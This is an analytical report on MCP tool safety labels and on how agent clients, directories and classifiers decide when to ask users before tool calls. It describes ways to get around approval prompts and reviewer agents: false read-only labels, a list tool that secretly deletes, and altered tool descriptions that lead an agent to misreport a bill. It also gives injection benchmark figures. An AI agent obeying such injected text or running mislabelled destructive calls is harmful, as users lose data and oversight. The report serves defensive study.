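Even in an attended session, a person doesn't have to answer every prompt, because Codex can pass requests to a reviewer agent, a second AI model that decides whether the action may go ahead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these requests include MCP calls that need approval because of their labels or their approval mode. The reviewer looks for destructive actions, lasting damage to security settings, data leaks and attempts to find credentials. It can allow low- and medium-risk actions, allows high-risk ones only with enough evidence that the user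 authorised them, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails, Codex does not run the action.

A model reviewer could make cautious defaults much easier to live with, because it doesn't tire of reading prompts. The extra model calls add cost, though. The reviewer also relies on the labels to flag the right actions, since according to OpenAI it evaluates only actions that already need approval.

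### VS Code and GitHub's server

VS Code uses a simpler rule. Yao and colleagues found in its source that it prompts before ordinary MCP calls, except for tools marked read-only and servers that run in a sandbox. A destructive label changes nothing, because the client would prompt anyway. On the notes server, VS Code would prompt for `add_note`, `set_title` and `delete_note`, as Codex does in its `writes` mode, but not for `list_notes`.

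VS Code skips the prompt both for tools labeled read-only and for sandboxed servers. The read-only exception relies on the server's author labeling the tool honestly, so a false label can let a tool that makes changes run without a prompt. A sandbox limits what the server can do on the user's machine even if the author is dishonest.

GitHub's MCP server offers a read-only mode, so a user who only wants the agent to read issues can choose once and avoid later questions about writing. About 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol post, which describes the mode as the closest thing in production to letting users filter tools by their labels. No MCP client offered that kind of filtering in March 2026. The 17% figure suggests some demand, but it's hard to say how much, because the other 83% may need to write or may never have found the setting.

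The same post reports that no client showed labels in its approval prompts at that time, so users saw whether a prompt appeared but not the label that affected it. Showing the labels seems useful even for people who distrust them. If a prompt for `delete_note` included the server's claim that the tool is read-only, many users would notice the mismatch and start to question the rest of the server.

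### The reward for a false read-only label

The main objection to all these rules is that a server's author can avoid prompts by labeling a tool falsely. A hostile author who marks `delete_note` read-only avoids the prompt in Codex's `auto` and `writes` modes and in VS Code. Marking the tool non-destructive and closed-world also avoids it in Codex's `auto` mode. The February change doesn't help, since a hostile author has no reason to set `destructiveHint` to true alongside the false claim.

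The change in defaults made dishonesty slightly riskier. Under the February rule, a hostile author could avoid most prompts by leaving the labels blank, and nobody can prove bad intent from an empty field. Under the November rule, the author has to write a false label to avoid them, and a researcher who finds a deletion tool labelled read-only can report it. But someone has to check the label first, and the tool may already have deleted the user's notes by then.

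Honest authors feel the same temptation, though less strongly. Vaughan advises them to label their read-only tools, because it takes minutes and spares users dozens of prompts per session. Marking every tool read-only takes no longer and spares users even more prompts. Few honest authors would mark `delete_note` that way, but some tools make only slight changes, such as one that fetches a message and marks it as read. An author who keeps hearing complaints about prompts will probably decide that such a tool counts as read-only.

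A call falsely labelled read-only also bypasses the reviewer agent, because it needs no approval and Codex therefore sends no request for review. A company that turned on automatic review to catch dishonest servers would review only the calls those servers labelled as risky and miss the ones they mislabelled.

Defenders of labels reply that no well-designed client relies on them alone. Codex appears to follow the Model Context Protocol post's advice to get safety guarantees from other controls. OpenAI describes Codex's security as two layers, a sandbox that limits what Codex can do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask the user. If the approval policy relies on a false label, the sandbox should still contain the damage.

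This reply overstates what Codex's sandbox can do for MCP tools. The sandbox applies to commands that the model writes and Codex runs, and by default it stops them from using the network or writing outside the working folder. A notes server on the internet runs its deletions outside the sandbox, so the sandbox can't stop them. Similarly, OpenAI notes in a comment in its sample configuration that its rules for sandboxed networking don't cover apps, connectors or MCP servers, which "use separate controls". Vaughan's claim that `writes` and the workspace sandbox together give "comprehensive coverage" is therefore too strong.

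Some of Codex's controls for MCP servers work even when a tool's label is false. The user can list the tools that Codex may call and leave out `delete_note`. If a remote server uses OAuth, a common system for granting a program limited access to an account, the user can request narrow permissions, such as `read:docs` in OpenAI's example. If a separate service holds the notes and enforces those permissions, it will refuse a deletion regardless of the tool's label.

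OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes settings that block any tool in an app if the tool is labeled destructive or open-world. An administrator could use them to keep an agent from deleting anything in Google Drive, as long as the tools are accurately labeled. But as OpenAI words the settings, a deletion tool with a false label would get through, and one with no label might too.

The reply therefore works when the user doesn't need write access. Someone who only wants summaries can give the server a read-only credential and let every call run, and a false label then does them little harm. But once the user grants permission to delete old drafts, the label the server's author wrote determines whether Codex asks before deleting the tax records.

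## The case for having the client classify tools and calls itself

The main argument for moving the labelling from the server to the client is that a false label harms the user far more than the server's author. If a false label lets an agent delete the user's tax records, for example, the author loses very little. The client already decides when to prompt the user, so it could also decide what counts as dangerous and apply one standard to every server.

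A client that writes its own labels can also cover tools that come without hints, and it can allow for what the user has at stake. A deleted note matters far more in a lawyer's case file than in a scratch account, and the server's developer can't know which it will be. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, takes the more moderate position that the client should use MCP's hints only alongside a local policy.

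The client's developers don't bear the loss, though. They hear complaints about prompts, as Codex's developers did, and the easiest way to reduce those complaints is to label more calls as safe. Client-side labelling therefore brings the decision more in line with the user's interests, but not fully.

A client can classify tools by applying rules to their names or by having a language model read each tool's name, description and schema. It can also classify each call by examining it together with its arguments.

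### Rules over tool names

A name rule is little more than a list of words. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module*, a documentation page for an agent framework, describes rules that label a tool by the words in its name. Words such as `list`, `get`, `read`, `search` and `query` mark it as read-only, `set` and `update` as idempotent, and `memory` and `session` as closed-world. The module runs inside the server, so the client still receives a server-declared label, but a client could apply the same rules to any tool list.

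On the notes server, these rules would mark `list_notes` as read-only. `add_note` and `delete_note` match none of the listed words, and `set_title` matches only the idempotent rule. If the client set every remaining hint to its cautious default, it would prompt for every tool except `list_notes`, which is nearly the same result as the author's careful labels gave.

The rules fail on tools that do more than their names suggest. A database server's `query` tool may accept any SQL statement, including one that deletes a table. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) uses keyword groups to sort 968 tools from a training dataset into 920 low-risk, 27 medium-risk and 21 high-risk tools. Its high-risk group includes `getusertoken` because it deals with authentication, but a rule that treats `get` tools as safe would let it run without a prompt. The boundaries between the groups are also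 debatable. `run-code` is in the medium-risk group and `python_exec` in the high-risk one, although both appear from their names to run whatever code the model writes.

Yao and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much such rules miss. They wrote a program, called an extractor, to find destructive tools in the source code of 1,000 repositories from MCP's official registry. The extractor looked for the code that registers each tool, then flagged the tool as possibly destructive if its name contained a verb such as "delete", "send" or "deploy" and didn't begin with a read verb such as "get". It also flagged any tool that had a destructive label, a description of its action as permanent, or code that asked for confirmation.

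As a check on the extractor's coverage, two language models listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, chosen at random. Of the 1,519 tools listed, 319 counted as destructive, and the extractor had missed 265 of those (83%).

Only part of that figure is evidence against name rules. The extractor never found 131 of the missed tools. Servers often register tools through a framework's own functions or generate them from a table, and the extractor didn't recognise that code. A client doesn't have this problem, because the server sends it the tool list.

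The extractor found 188 destructive tools but flagged only 54 of them, or 29%. The relevant failure is the other 134, which none of its tests flagged. A rule that checked only names for the same verbs could have caught at most those 54, since it would have lacked the extractor's other tests.

The 29% is a rough figure. All 265 missed tools came from 17 of the 40 repositories, so a few servers with unusual names could change it a lot. The definition of "destructive" was also broad, and human annotators who checked a separate sample thought some of the actions, such as renaming a project, were reversible. A client could also have used the tools' own labels, since 60 of the 265 missed tools had labels marking them as destructive. It might see labels that the extractor missed, because the extractor can miss a label that the code sets indirectly, while the client receives the finished label.

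A longer list of verbs would catch more destructive tools but also more harmless ones. The existing list was already imprecise. Yao and colleagues closely examined 366 flagged tools and found that 97 were not destructive.

The effect of a miss depends on what the client does with a tool name it doesn't recognise. If it treats the tool as harmless, as the extractor did, it runs destructive tools without asking. If it automatically runs only tools with a read verb in their names and prompts for the rest, an unfamiliar name leads at worst to a needless prompt. The second design is much safer, but it still runs a destructive tool without asking if the name sounds harmless, and the coverage check doesn't show how common such tools are.

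### Labels from a language model

A language model can infer from the name `purge_workspace` that the tool deletes things, without needing a list of verbs. It can also read the description and the schema, where an argument named `sql` is a strong clue that `query` does more than read.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, use a model in this way. RATION is an access-control system for agents, built by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers. Before any task starts, a language model receives each tool's name, description and parameters and returns one of three labels:

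- Read, if the tool retrieves information without modifying it.
- Write, if it creates, changes or removes stored data.
- Execute, if it starts an interaction with an outside party.

These labels are coarser than MCP's hints in one respect. `add_note` and `delete_note` are both labeled Write, so a client can't tell from the label alone that `delete_note` is destructive.

RATION doesn't stop a call just because the tool is labelled Write. Instead, it uses the labels to count:

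1. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as scheduling or payments.
2. For each category, RATION looks at past runs without attacks and sets a limit on Write and Execute calls at the 95th percentile, which is a number that about 95% of those runs did not exceed.
3. When a new request arrives, a model picks its category.
4. As the agent works, a monitor counts its Write and Execute calls together. If the next call would exceed the limit, the monitor holds it and tells the agent to reread the user's request and reconsider.
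5. The monitor then raises the limit by half, and the agent can propose the call again if it still thinks the call is necessary.

RATION similarly limits the total number of tool calls and the amount of text the model processes. It also blocks any tool that past runs in the same category never used.

The tidying session from the Codex comparison had six reads of the list and six changes to the notes. If the limit for such tasks were six changes, the session would finish without interruption, and RATION would hold a seventh change caused by a prompt injection. But an injected deletion early in the session would be an ordinary Write call within the limit. The benchmarks had no user to consult. In an interactive product, Du and colleagues expect the monitor to ask the user what to do.

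RATION was tested on four prompt injection benchmarks. On DTap, the hardest, attackers achieved their goal in 38.7% of runs without a defence and 16.5% with RATION. The agent also completed the user's task slightly more often with RATION. On the other three benchmarks, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time with RATION in place.

The Read, Write and Execute labels probably contributed little to this. Du and colleagues added RATION's controls one at a time, ending with three limits on calls and text, only one of which uses the labels. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, those limits cut the attack success rate from 5.9% to 1.4%, but they also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. They made no difference to attacks on DTap's telecom tasks.

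These results also measure a whole system, so they don't show how often a label was right. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this with MCPSEC, a program that uses a language model to judge tools from their names, descriptions and schemas alone. MCPSEC labels the path by which outside text, such as a web page or a colleague's comment, could pass through a tool and reach the model as a prompt injection. It doesn't label tools as read-only or destructive, and the closest MCP hint to its labels is `openWorldHint`.

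The researchers ran MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, and it flagged 143 as vulnerable. Human evaluators then judged those 143 for themselves on four properties, first from the same text MCPSEC had used and then with the source code. The table shows how often MCPSEC's labels matched the evaluators' judgments.

| Property | What the label records | Match, same text | Match, with source code |
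|---|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | Whether outside text reaches the model intact | 83.9% | 67.1% |
| Semantic expressiveness | Whether the output is free text or something narrow, such as an ID | 86.7% | 62.9% |
| Sanitization | Whether the server filters out injected instructions | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Attacker controllability | How easily an attacker could plant the text | 86.7% | not reassessed |
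| Mean | | 83.6% | 66.4% |

The 83.6% agreement shows that a model and a person usually draw the same conclusions from a tool's description, but not that those conclusions are true. On the three properties that the evaluators reassessed after seeing the code, average agreement fell from 82.5% to 66.4%. MCPSEC's labels hadn't changed, so the whole drop came from the evaluators changing their minds.

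Tool descriptions usually explain what a tool is for but not what it returns. In 38 of the 143 cases, the code didn't fully support the attack that MCPSEC had predicted. In 24 of these, the tool reduced the outside text to something like an identifier or a count, which couldn't contain an instruction. These mistakes overstate the danger, so in a client that relied on the labels, they would mostly cause unnecessary prompts. MCPSEC missed only one of the 95 tools that the researchers confirmed as vulnerable.

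The 66.4% figure isn't the accuracy of a model that sorts tools into read-only and destructive. A model may well do better at spotting deletions, because a tool's author is more likely to mention that it deletes notes than to specify the exact form of its output, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Classifying each call with its arguments

A model can give the `query` tool only one label, even with a good reading of its description. That label has to allow for the most harmful statement the tool accepts, so the client would ask the user even before harmless lookups. If the client waits until the agent has filled in the arguments, it can classify each call instead.

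Younesi's risk tiers work this way. They belong to StepGate, a system in which a small model on the user's own device proposes each action and a larger model takes over the difficult ones. The tiers run from R0 to R3 and depend on how reversible an action is and how much it affects. Applied to the `query` tool with some invented calls, they might come out like this:

| Tier | Younesi's definition, in brief | Call to `query` |
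|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads only | `SELECT title FROM notes` |
| R1 | A reversible change with little impact | `INSERT INTO notes ...`, which adds one note |
| R2 | A change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | `GRANT SELECT ON notes TO partner`, which lets someone else read the notes |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | `DROP TABLE notes` |

All four calls go to the same tool, so they share its name and hints. A client with this information could run the `SELECT` immediately and save its strongest warning for the `DROP`.

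Younesi rates adding a private calendar event or renaming a file in the user's own workspace as R1, rescheduling a meeting and notifying the attendees as R2, and deleting a recurring event as R3. By that standard, `set_title` would be R1 and `delete_note` would be R3, whereas the two tools get identical labels under MCP's hints, even when the hints are used carefully.

The tiers are useful terms for describing risk, but nobody has shown that they protect users. Younesi assigned them by fixed rules before the test, calls them research annotations, and uses them to adjust how readily StepGate sends a step to the larger model. When the same share of steps went to that model, removing the risk information did not change task success and added one wrong risky action in 52 steps, which could easily be chance.

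Classifying calls also takes more work. A program can recognise `DROP TABLE` fairly easily, but a tool that accepts any shell command is much harder to judge. Du and colleagues also mention that free-form commands give a policy less structure to check.

Another advantage of arguments is that the model, rather than the server, fills them in, and the client can compare them with what the user asked for. To do this, RATION uses a language model before the task begins to turn any limits in the user's request into rules, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum payment. If the user asks the agent to delete "old draft", a rule could allow `delete_note` for that title only. The injected call to delete the tax records would then fail, whatever label the tool had.

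These rules accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks in RATION's tests. On their own, they reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1% on AgentDyn and from 42.3% to 14.7% on DTap's telecom tasks. But they depend on the user being specific. If someone writes "tidy up my notes", the client has no titles to compare the call with.

Some coding agents already classify calls by default. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen Code, a fork of Gemini CLI, replaced the original's approval prompt for MCP calls with a language-model classifier. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, file edits inside the workspace and built-in read-only tools skip the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a similar change for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* quotes documentation describing a separate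 model that reads the conversation and checks whether each action "matches what you asked for".

### How independent the client's label is

Client-side labelling can fail when a server misrepresents what its tools do, even though it is meant to free the user from relying on the server's author. The hostile server from earlier has a `list_notes` tool that secretly deletes every note. A name rule marks the tool read-only because its name contains `list`. A language model labels it Read because its description says it lists notes. A call-level classifier receives a call with no arguments, which looks like R0. All three let the deletion run without a prompt, as would a client that accepted a false `readOnlyHint`. Comparing the call with the user's request doesn't help either, because the user did ask for a list.

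A language model may even be easier to fool than a client that reads hints, because a tool description can include sentences written to persuade the model, whereas a hint can only be true or false. Du and colleagues assumed in their design that tool descriptions are trustworthy, then tested it with two automated attack methods that search for weaknesses. The attack success rate on DTap's telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and 15.7% with the other, and every successful attack relied on an altered tool description.

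In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule to the description of `query_bill` that told the agent to round up to the next $10. The agent looked up a bill for $75.89 and reported $80.00. The description misled the agent, not the model that labels tools, and Read was still the correct label. But the labelling model works from the same kind of text. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and repeated the attacks, the success rate fell to 1.2%. A client can also restore the original if an honest server's description changes later, but it has no honest original to restore if the author was hostile from the start.

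Client-inferred labels do much better against carelessness. A wrong hint doesn't affect how the server works, so an honest developer may not notice it for months. A wrong name or description is harder to overlook, because the model uses both to choose a tool and will start choosing the wrong one. Honest developers therefore have a practical reason to keep names and descriptions accurate. A client could also compare its inferred label with the hint and prompt the user when they conflict, such as when a tool called `delete_note` is marked read-only.

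To classify tools independently, the client needs evidence that the server's author didn't write for it to read. It could use the source code. Language models seem fairly good at classifying tools this way. Yao and colleagues used two models to label their main sample, gave them access to each repository, and found that they agreed on whether a tool was destructive 89% of the time. When human annotators checked 60 of the tools, their judgment matched the models' final label for 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. The client could also run the tool on a test account and see what changes. Either method would probably expose the false `list_notes`, as long as the server runs the published code and doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

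A remote server does not expose its running code or its effects. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 active servers in the official registry (16%) offered a remote address but no downloadable package or link to source code. Even a remote server with a public repository may be running different code. The client could list the notes before and after a call, but the server being checked would supply both lists. If a separate service holds the data, the client can check it there directly.

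For servers whose code is available, the obstacle is mostly cost. MCPSEC's analysis of names, descriptions and schemas cost an average of $1.65 per server. Reading the code would cost more. One server in the sample, a community project for Atlassian's products, has over 20,000 lines. Every client that assigned its own labels would have to do this work separately and repeat it for each new version of the server.

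## The case for labels checked or assigned by a directory

A directory can do the expensive part of classification once and share the result. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August. MCPSEC's text analysis cost $1.65 per server, so analyzing all of them at that rate would cost about $36,000, which one directory could easily afford.

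A directory can also refuse to list a server until the author corrects a label, and it can remove the server later. The argument for ignoring labels relied on authors facing no penalty for a false label, but a directory can impose one.

How far a client can rely on a listed server's labels depends on what happened before the listing. There are four main arrangements:

- A registry repeats what servers declare about themselves. The official registry doesn't even do this for labels, because, as Kraishan found, its records have no field for tool definitions.
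- A directory requires labels without checking whether they are true. This deals with missing labels but not false ones.
- A directory compares each label with what the tool does and turns away servers whose labels don't match.
- A reviewing body assigns its own labels, which the client uses in place of the server's.

Anthropic requires labels from every server it lists and tests the tools of some. OpenAI tries to check labels against behaviour. Labels that a third party assigns tool by tool seem to be very rare. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner, run by Bharti, that uses a language model to issue advisory verdicts on servers in the official registry. The model reads only the registry's description of each server, which is limited to 100 characters, so if the description is "Manage your notes", the verdict is the same for `list_notes` and `delete_note`.

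### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's directory lists remote MCP servers, which Anthropic calls connectors. The directory's policy requires servers to provide "all applicable annotations", in particular `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `title`. It also requires tool descriptions to match what the tools do.

Anthropic's checklist for authors is more specific. It calls for `readOnlyHint: true` on read-only tools and `destructiveHint: true` on tools that "modify or delete data". Taken literally, the second rule makes `add_note` destructive, which it isn't under the protocol's schema.

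Anthropic also rejects any tool that mixes safe and unsafe web requests, such as an `api_request` tool that can either fetch a record or delete it. The author has to split it into separate tools, even if its description explains the difference. This rule probably improves the accuracy of labels more than the requirement to add them does, since no single value of `readOnlyHint` fits a tool that makes both kinds of request. However, Anthropic accepts tools that take free-form queries if their descriptions name the service they call, so some version of the `query` tool might still get into the directory.

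In spring 2026, Anthropic's help page listed missing annotations as the most common problem with directory submissions, responsible for 30% of rejections. Many authors therefore leave labels out even when a directory requires them, though the figure doesn't measure how many labels were false. The page's own example may have contributed to the problem. It puts `readOnlyHint` next to the tool's name, but the protocol expects it inside `annotations`, so a tool that followed the example exactly would still be unannotated.

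Authors now submit servers through a portal. According to Anthropic, the portal flags tools that lack titles or annotations and uses the server's own labels to sort the rest into read-only and write tools. After an automatic scan for policy compliance, the server appears in the directory by default as a Community connector. Anthropic may later select it for Verified review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Anthropic selects servers that seem highly useful to Claude users, and these may not be the ones that could do the most damage.

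Anthropic explains to users what its review labels mean:

| Review label | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Verified | Tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and found that the server met the directory policy at the time |
| Community | Screened the server before listing it, without an in-depth review |
| Custom | Nothing, because the user added the server directly |

Anthropic has scaled back its claims about the Verified label. In June 2026, its *Connector verification* described the label as a review "for quality and security". By November, Anthropic had changed the description to quality and compatibility and added a warning that verification "isn't a security audit".

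Neither version guarantees that anyone compared the hints with the tools' behaviour. A reviewer who calls `delete_note` and sees a note disappear would probably notice if the tool were labelled read-only. But a functional test mainly establishes that a tool works, so a `list_notes` tool that returned the right notes and also copied them to a stranger would pass.

Claude also runs a connector's tools the same way whether its review label is Community or Verified. A Community server's read-only label therefore seems to count as much as a Verified server's when Claude decides whether to ask the user. A supporter of directory review would want the client to trust the Verified server more, because it has been tested.

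### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which are packages that can include an MCP server. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require authors to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to true or false on every tool, so clients don't need to apply the protocol's defaults.

The guidelines also settle some questions that the schema leaves to the author. Overwriting counts as destructive, and an action can be destructive even if it can be undone, so `set_title` needs `destructiveHint: true`. A tool confined to a private account can be closed-world even if the account is on the internet. These rules give the notes server the same labels as the careful author did, plus an explicit `destructiveHint: false` on `list_notes`.

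For a time, authors also had to explain each value in writing. OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced this requirement for the submission form, but the guidelines now say that the explanations "are no longer required". OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still mention them and add that an explanation can't override a label. If a server sets `readOnlyHint` to false and its author writes that the tool is "functionally read-only", OpenAI tells the author to correct the server and scan it again.

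OpenAI therefore checks labels but does not assign them. One advantage is that the correction is made on the server itself, so every other client that connects also receives it.

OpenAI lists a mismatch between a label and a tool's behaviour among its reasons for rejection. It uses automated scans to find mismatches and may add manual reviews. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the plugin's author supplies five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it shouldn't, and a test account if the server needs one. Because the author chooses the test cases, a hostile author can pick cases in which the server behaves well.

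It's also unclear how much testing takes place. In the discussion under the Roundup, one developer whose rejection cited failed test cases could find no log entries suggesting that anyone had called the server. That is only one complaint, but neither company appears to have published how often its review catches a false label.

### The dispute over a checkout link

Some labels are hard to judge even when everyone involved is honest. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, ManuelDario asked OpenAI's developer forum for help after a fifth rejection. OpenAI had objected to the developer name and said that the annotations on "one or more" tools didn't seem to match their behaviour, but it didn't name the tools.

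ManuelDario asked about `get-checkout-link`, a tool that creates or retrieves a checkout link or session with a payment provider. The tool doesn't place an order, charge anyone or change account data, and the user has to complete the checkout separately. In a forum reply, someone signing as "Mark G." recommended labelling it read-only, non-destructive and open-world, saying that it doesn't create or change any data.

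That advice seems wrong for a tool that creates sessions. If the payment provider opens a new session for each call, the call leaves a record behind, and OpenAI's current guidelines require `readOnlyHint: false` for tools that persist artifacts or start stateful workflows. If the tool only looks up an existing link, `true` would be correct. Since the tool can do either, `false` seems better.

Under its November rule, Codex would run the tool without asking the user if the tool had the first set of labels, but would ask first if it had the second. But the prompt would give the user very little protection, because an unwanted checkout link costs nothing until somebody pays.

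In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim received the same objection about a similar tool, which was labeled read-only but created a session on the developer's own server. Hyunje_kim came to the opposite conclusion and planned to change the read-only label to false.

The two threads also contain different definitions of `openWorldHint`. Mark G. applied it to anything outside the local sandbox, including any external API, which would make a private online notes account open-world. Someone replying to Hyunje_kim conceded that the hint "isn't super well-defined" and tied it to effects that someone other than the user can see, which would make a web search closed-world. Under OpenAI's current guidelines, the notes account is closed-world and the web search is open-world.

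Neither thread records whether the new labels passed. ManuelDario had already set `openWorldHint` to true on every tool before the exchange, hoping that label was the problem. Another developer, writing under the Roundup, was on a fourth rejection after waiting one to two weeks each time, and asked OpenAI to name the faulty annotation. When rejections give so little detail, authors have a reason to try whichever labels might pass, even false ones. OpenAI's newer submission guide describes a better process, in which authors can see the findings for each tool and appeal them.

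### What can change after a review

A review covers the server as it was when the reviewer saw it. Anthropic lets developers with a connector in its directory add, change or remove tools by deploying new code, without resubmitting the connector. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools on the next connection. The current page no longer rules out a scheduled re-review, and the directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews" without describing them.

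Anthropic says that changing a published server's display name requires a new review. The author of a notes server would need one to rename it from "Notes" to "Notebook", but could relabel its `delete_note` tool as read-only without any review.

OpenAI handles changes to tools more strictly. It stores the approved definitions, including the annotations, and scans published servers daily. If a definition has changed, the old one stays in use until the new one passes automated checks.

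This is a form of definition pinning. A client can also pin definitions itself by storing hashes of the approved ones, as *MCP-38* recommends, and treating a tool as unapproved when its hash changes.

The table applies these methods to four changes that the author of the notes server might make.

| Change | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | Client that pins definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
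| `delete_note` gets a read-only label | Takes effect on the next connection | The old label stays until the new one passes | The client notices |
| The server adds a `purge_notes` tool | Available on the next connection | Unavailable until it passes | The client notices |
| `list_notes` starts deleting notes, with the same definition | Takes effect immediately | Takes effect immediately | The client doesn't notice |
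| The listing moves to a different host | Existing users stay on the old one | The author must submit a new plugin | The client notices only if it pins the host too |

The entries for a new host come from Anthropic's overview of its directory and OpenAI's review requirements.

The third change is the most worrying because none of the methods catches it. OpenAI explains that it keeps the definition but not a copy of the server's code, and that changes to the code take effect before a scan can find them. For a server on the user's own machine, the client can also pin a hash of the whole software package, as Kraishan recommends.

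In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. They installed 16 published servers at fixed versions and sent the same test calls to 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools began to give different responses. A reviewer's observations of those seven would have been partly out of date, though the changes don't mean that the servers had turned hostile or that a read-only tool had started to write.

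Under the proposed remedy, ProbeID, a reviewer records a tool's responses to a set of test calls when the tool is admitted. The client later repeats a secret random selection of those calls and compares the results. In one experiment, 64 test calls were enough to catch every altered tool whose alteration changed the response to at least one recorded call. Two other altered tools always passed because none of the recorded calls triggered the altered behavior.

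The method also misses any behavior that doesn't change the tool's response, such as a `list_notes` tool that secretly copies the notes elsewhere. Repeatedly testing `delete_note` would require an account with many notes that can be safely deleted.

Studies of the official registry give some idea of how often a directory would have to review servers again. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or internet address between versions. For 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while a description or destination changed. About nine in ten of those servers had reworded their descriptions, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves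 were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti followed all the registry's entries for 89 days and found much less change than Kraishan did. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan looked at the whole history of servers that had published updates, while Bharti included the many that never change. Neither study could observe label changes, since the registry doesn't store labels.

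Bharti tested a way to save money by reviewing only the servers that had changed most often in the past. Reviewing the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and about a tenth once new servers were included. Bharti recommends checking a description again whenever its hash changes, and rechecking the whole catalogue periodically.

The registry had about 39 description changes a day near the end of the study. If tool definitions changed at the same rate, which nobody has measured, repeating MCPSEC's analysis after each change would cost about $64 a day. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a directory not to re-review tools, at least for changes to the text.

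### Attested admission

A client from another company can't tell whether a label has passed OpenAI's review, because the label looks the same either way. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a signed document that any client could check. Metere's company, Enclawed, already uses the system in its own products. It works as follows:

1. The server's operator writes a short file that gives the server's identity, publisher and version. The file also states a clearance, which is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle.
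2. Someone signs the file with a private key that the client's organisation has approved for that level of clearance.
3. The server publishes the file at a standard web address.
4. Before calling any tool, the client fetches the file. It checks that the file is for an MCP server, that an approved and unexpired key signed it, and that the key may vouch for the stated clearance.
5. The client then confirms that the signature matches the contents, that the clearance is high enough for the task and, if the file names particular hosts, that the server is on one of them.
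6. If any check fails, a strict client refuses the connection and a permissive one shows a warning.
7. Before each call, the client repeats the checks and looks for the tool's name on a list of allowed tools for that server. It refuses any tool that isn't there.

The signature proves who vouched for the server, but not that they examined it. In Metere's example, the publisher and the signer are the same company. A directory could hold the signing key instead. Its signature would mean more if it tested servers first, but the proposal doesn't require testing.

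The file also contains none of the four hints, and its clearance applies to the whole server, so `list_notes` and `delete_note` get the same level. The list of allowed tools separates them, but the client's side writes that list without help from a third party. A tool on the list can still do something harmful, and the checks don't confirm that the server is running the version named in the file. Metere acknowledges that the system doesn't detect later changes in behaviour and can't quickly revoke a compromised key.

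In Metere's tests, the client refused all 27,025 disguised tool names that a language model invented and all 14,378 forged files, as expected of software that accepts only exact names and valid signatures. These results suggest that the checks work as designed, but do not show whether a signer's judgment is good.

The main real-world example, Google's Gmail server, doesn't use the signed file. Google doesn't publish one for it, so Enclawed skips that check and relies on its own signed connector settings, with a list of allowed tools.

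A directory could adapt the format by signing a hash of each tool's definition together with the hints it had checked. Clients from any company could then confirm that the directory had reviewed the tool and detect later changes to the definition. Metere leaves clearance for individual tools to future work.

Stacklok (2026), a company that runs a curated registry of MCP servers, similarly wants its registry to be a "trust broker" for labels. It already checks that a server's package was built from the expected source code. In the company's post, chief executive Craig McLuckie calls comparing labels with the source code the "natural next step". According to the questions and answers below the post, however, Stacklok has already verified the labels in its registry. The post includes no results, so it is safer to assume that this checking is still planned.

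### Unlisted servers and the directory's owner

Directory review doesn't cover servers outside the directory, so a client needs some other rule for them. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in Anthropic's directory on 19 June 2026, less than 2% of the number of servers in the official registry two months later. Listed servers probably receive a much higher share of actual tool calls, because people use well-known services more. The directory may also have grown since June through the automatic listing of servers as Community connectors, though these get a lighter review. But users can still add an unlisted server by its address, and Anthropic now accepts local servers only as part of a plugin.

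Anthropic and OpenAI also have conflicting incentives as directory owners. Each writes the rules for labels, reviews the servers and makes the client that decides when to prompt the user. They benefit from a large directory and, like other client developers, from fewer prompts, which gives them some reason to be lenient about a read-only label. They also have a reason to be strict, because users would blame them if a listed server deleted their tax records. An independent directory wouldn't have the same reason to be lenient, but it would have to persuade client developers to use its labels and find funding for its reviews.

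Removal is the strongest penalty either company can impose on an author. OpenAI investigates reports from users and can remove a plugin at any time without notice. It also verifies the identity of the person or business behind each plugin, which makes it harder for a dishonest author to return under another name. Anthropic accepts submissions from anyone on a paid plan and doesn't require proof that they own the server's domain. In both directories, removal depends on somebody noticing the problem. A false read-only label makes that less likely, because the harmful call may run without the user being asked.

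## How many tools carry labels, and whether the labels are true

A directory can punish a false label only if somebody finds it, and nobody knows how many labels are false. Labels are much easier to count than to check, because any program can connect to a server and request its tool list. Three teams have published counts that together cover just over 100,000 tools. But a label may only repeat the protocol's defaults, and one that differs from them may be wrong.

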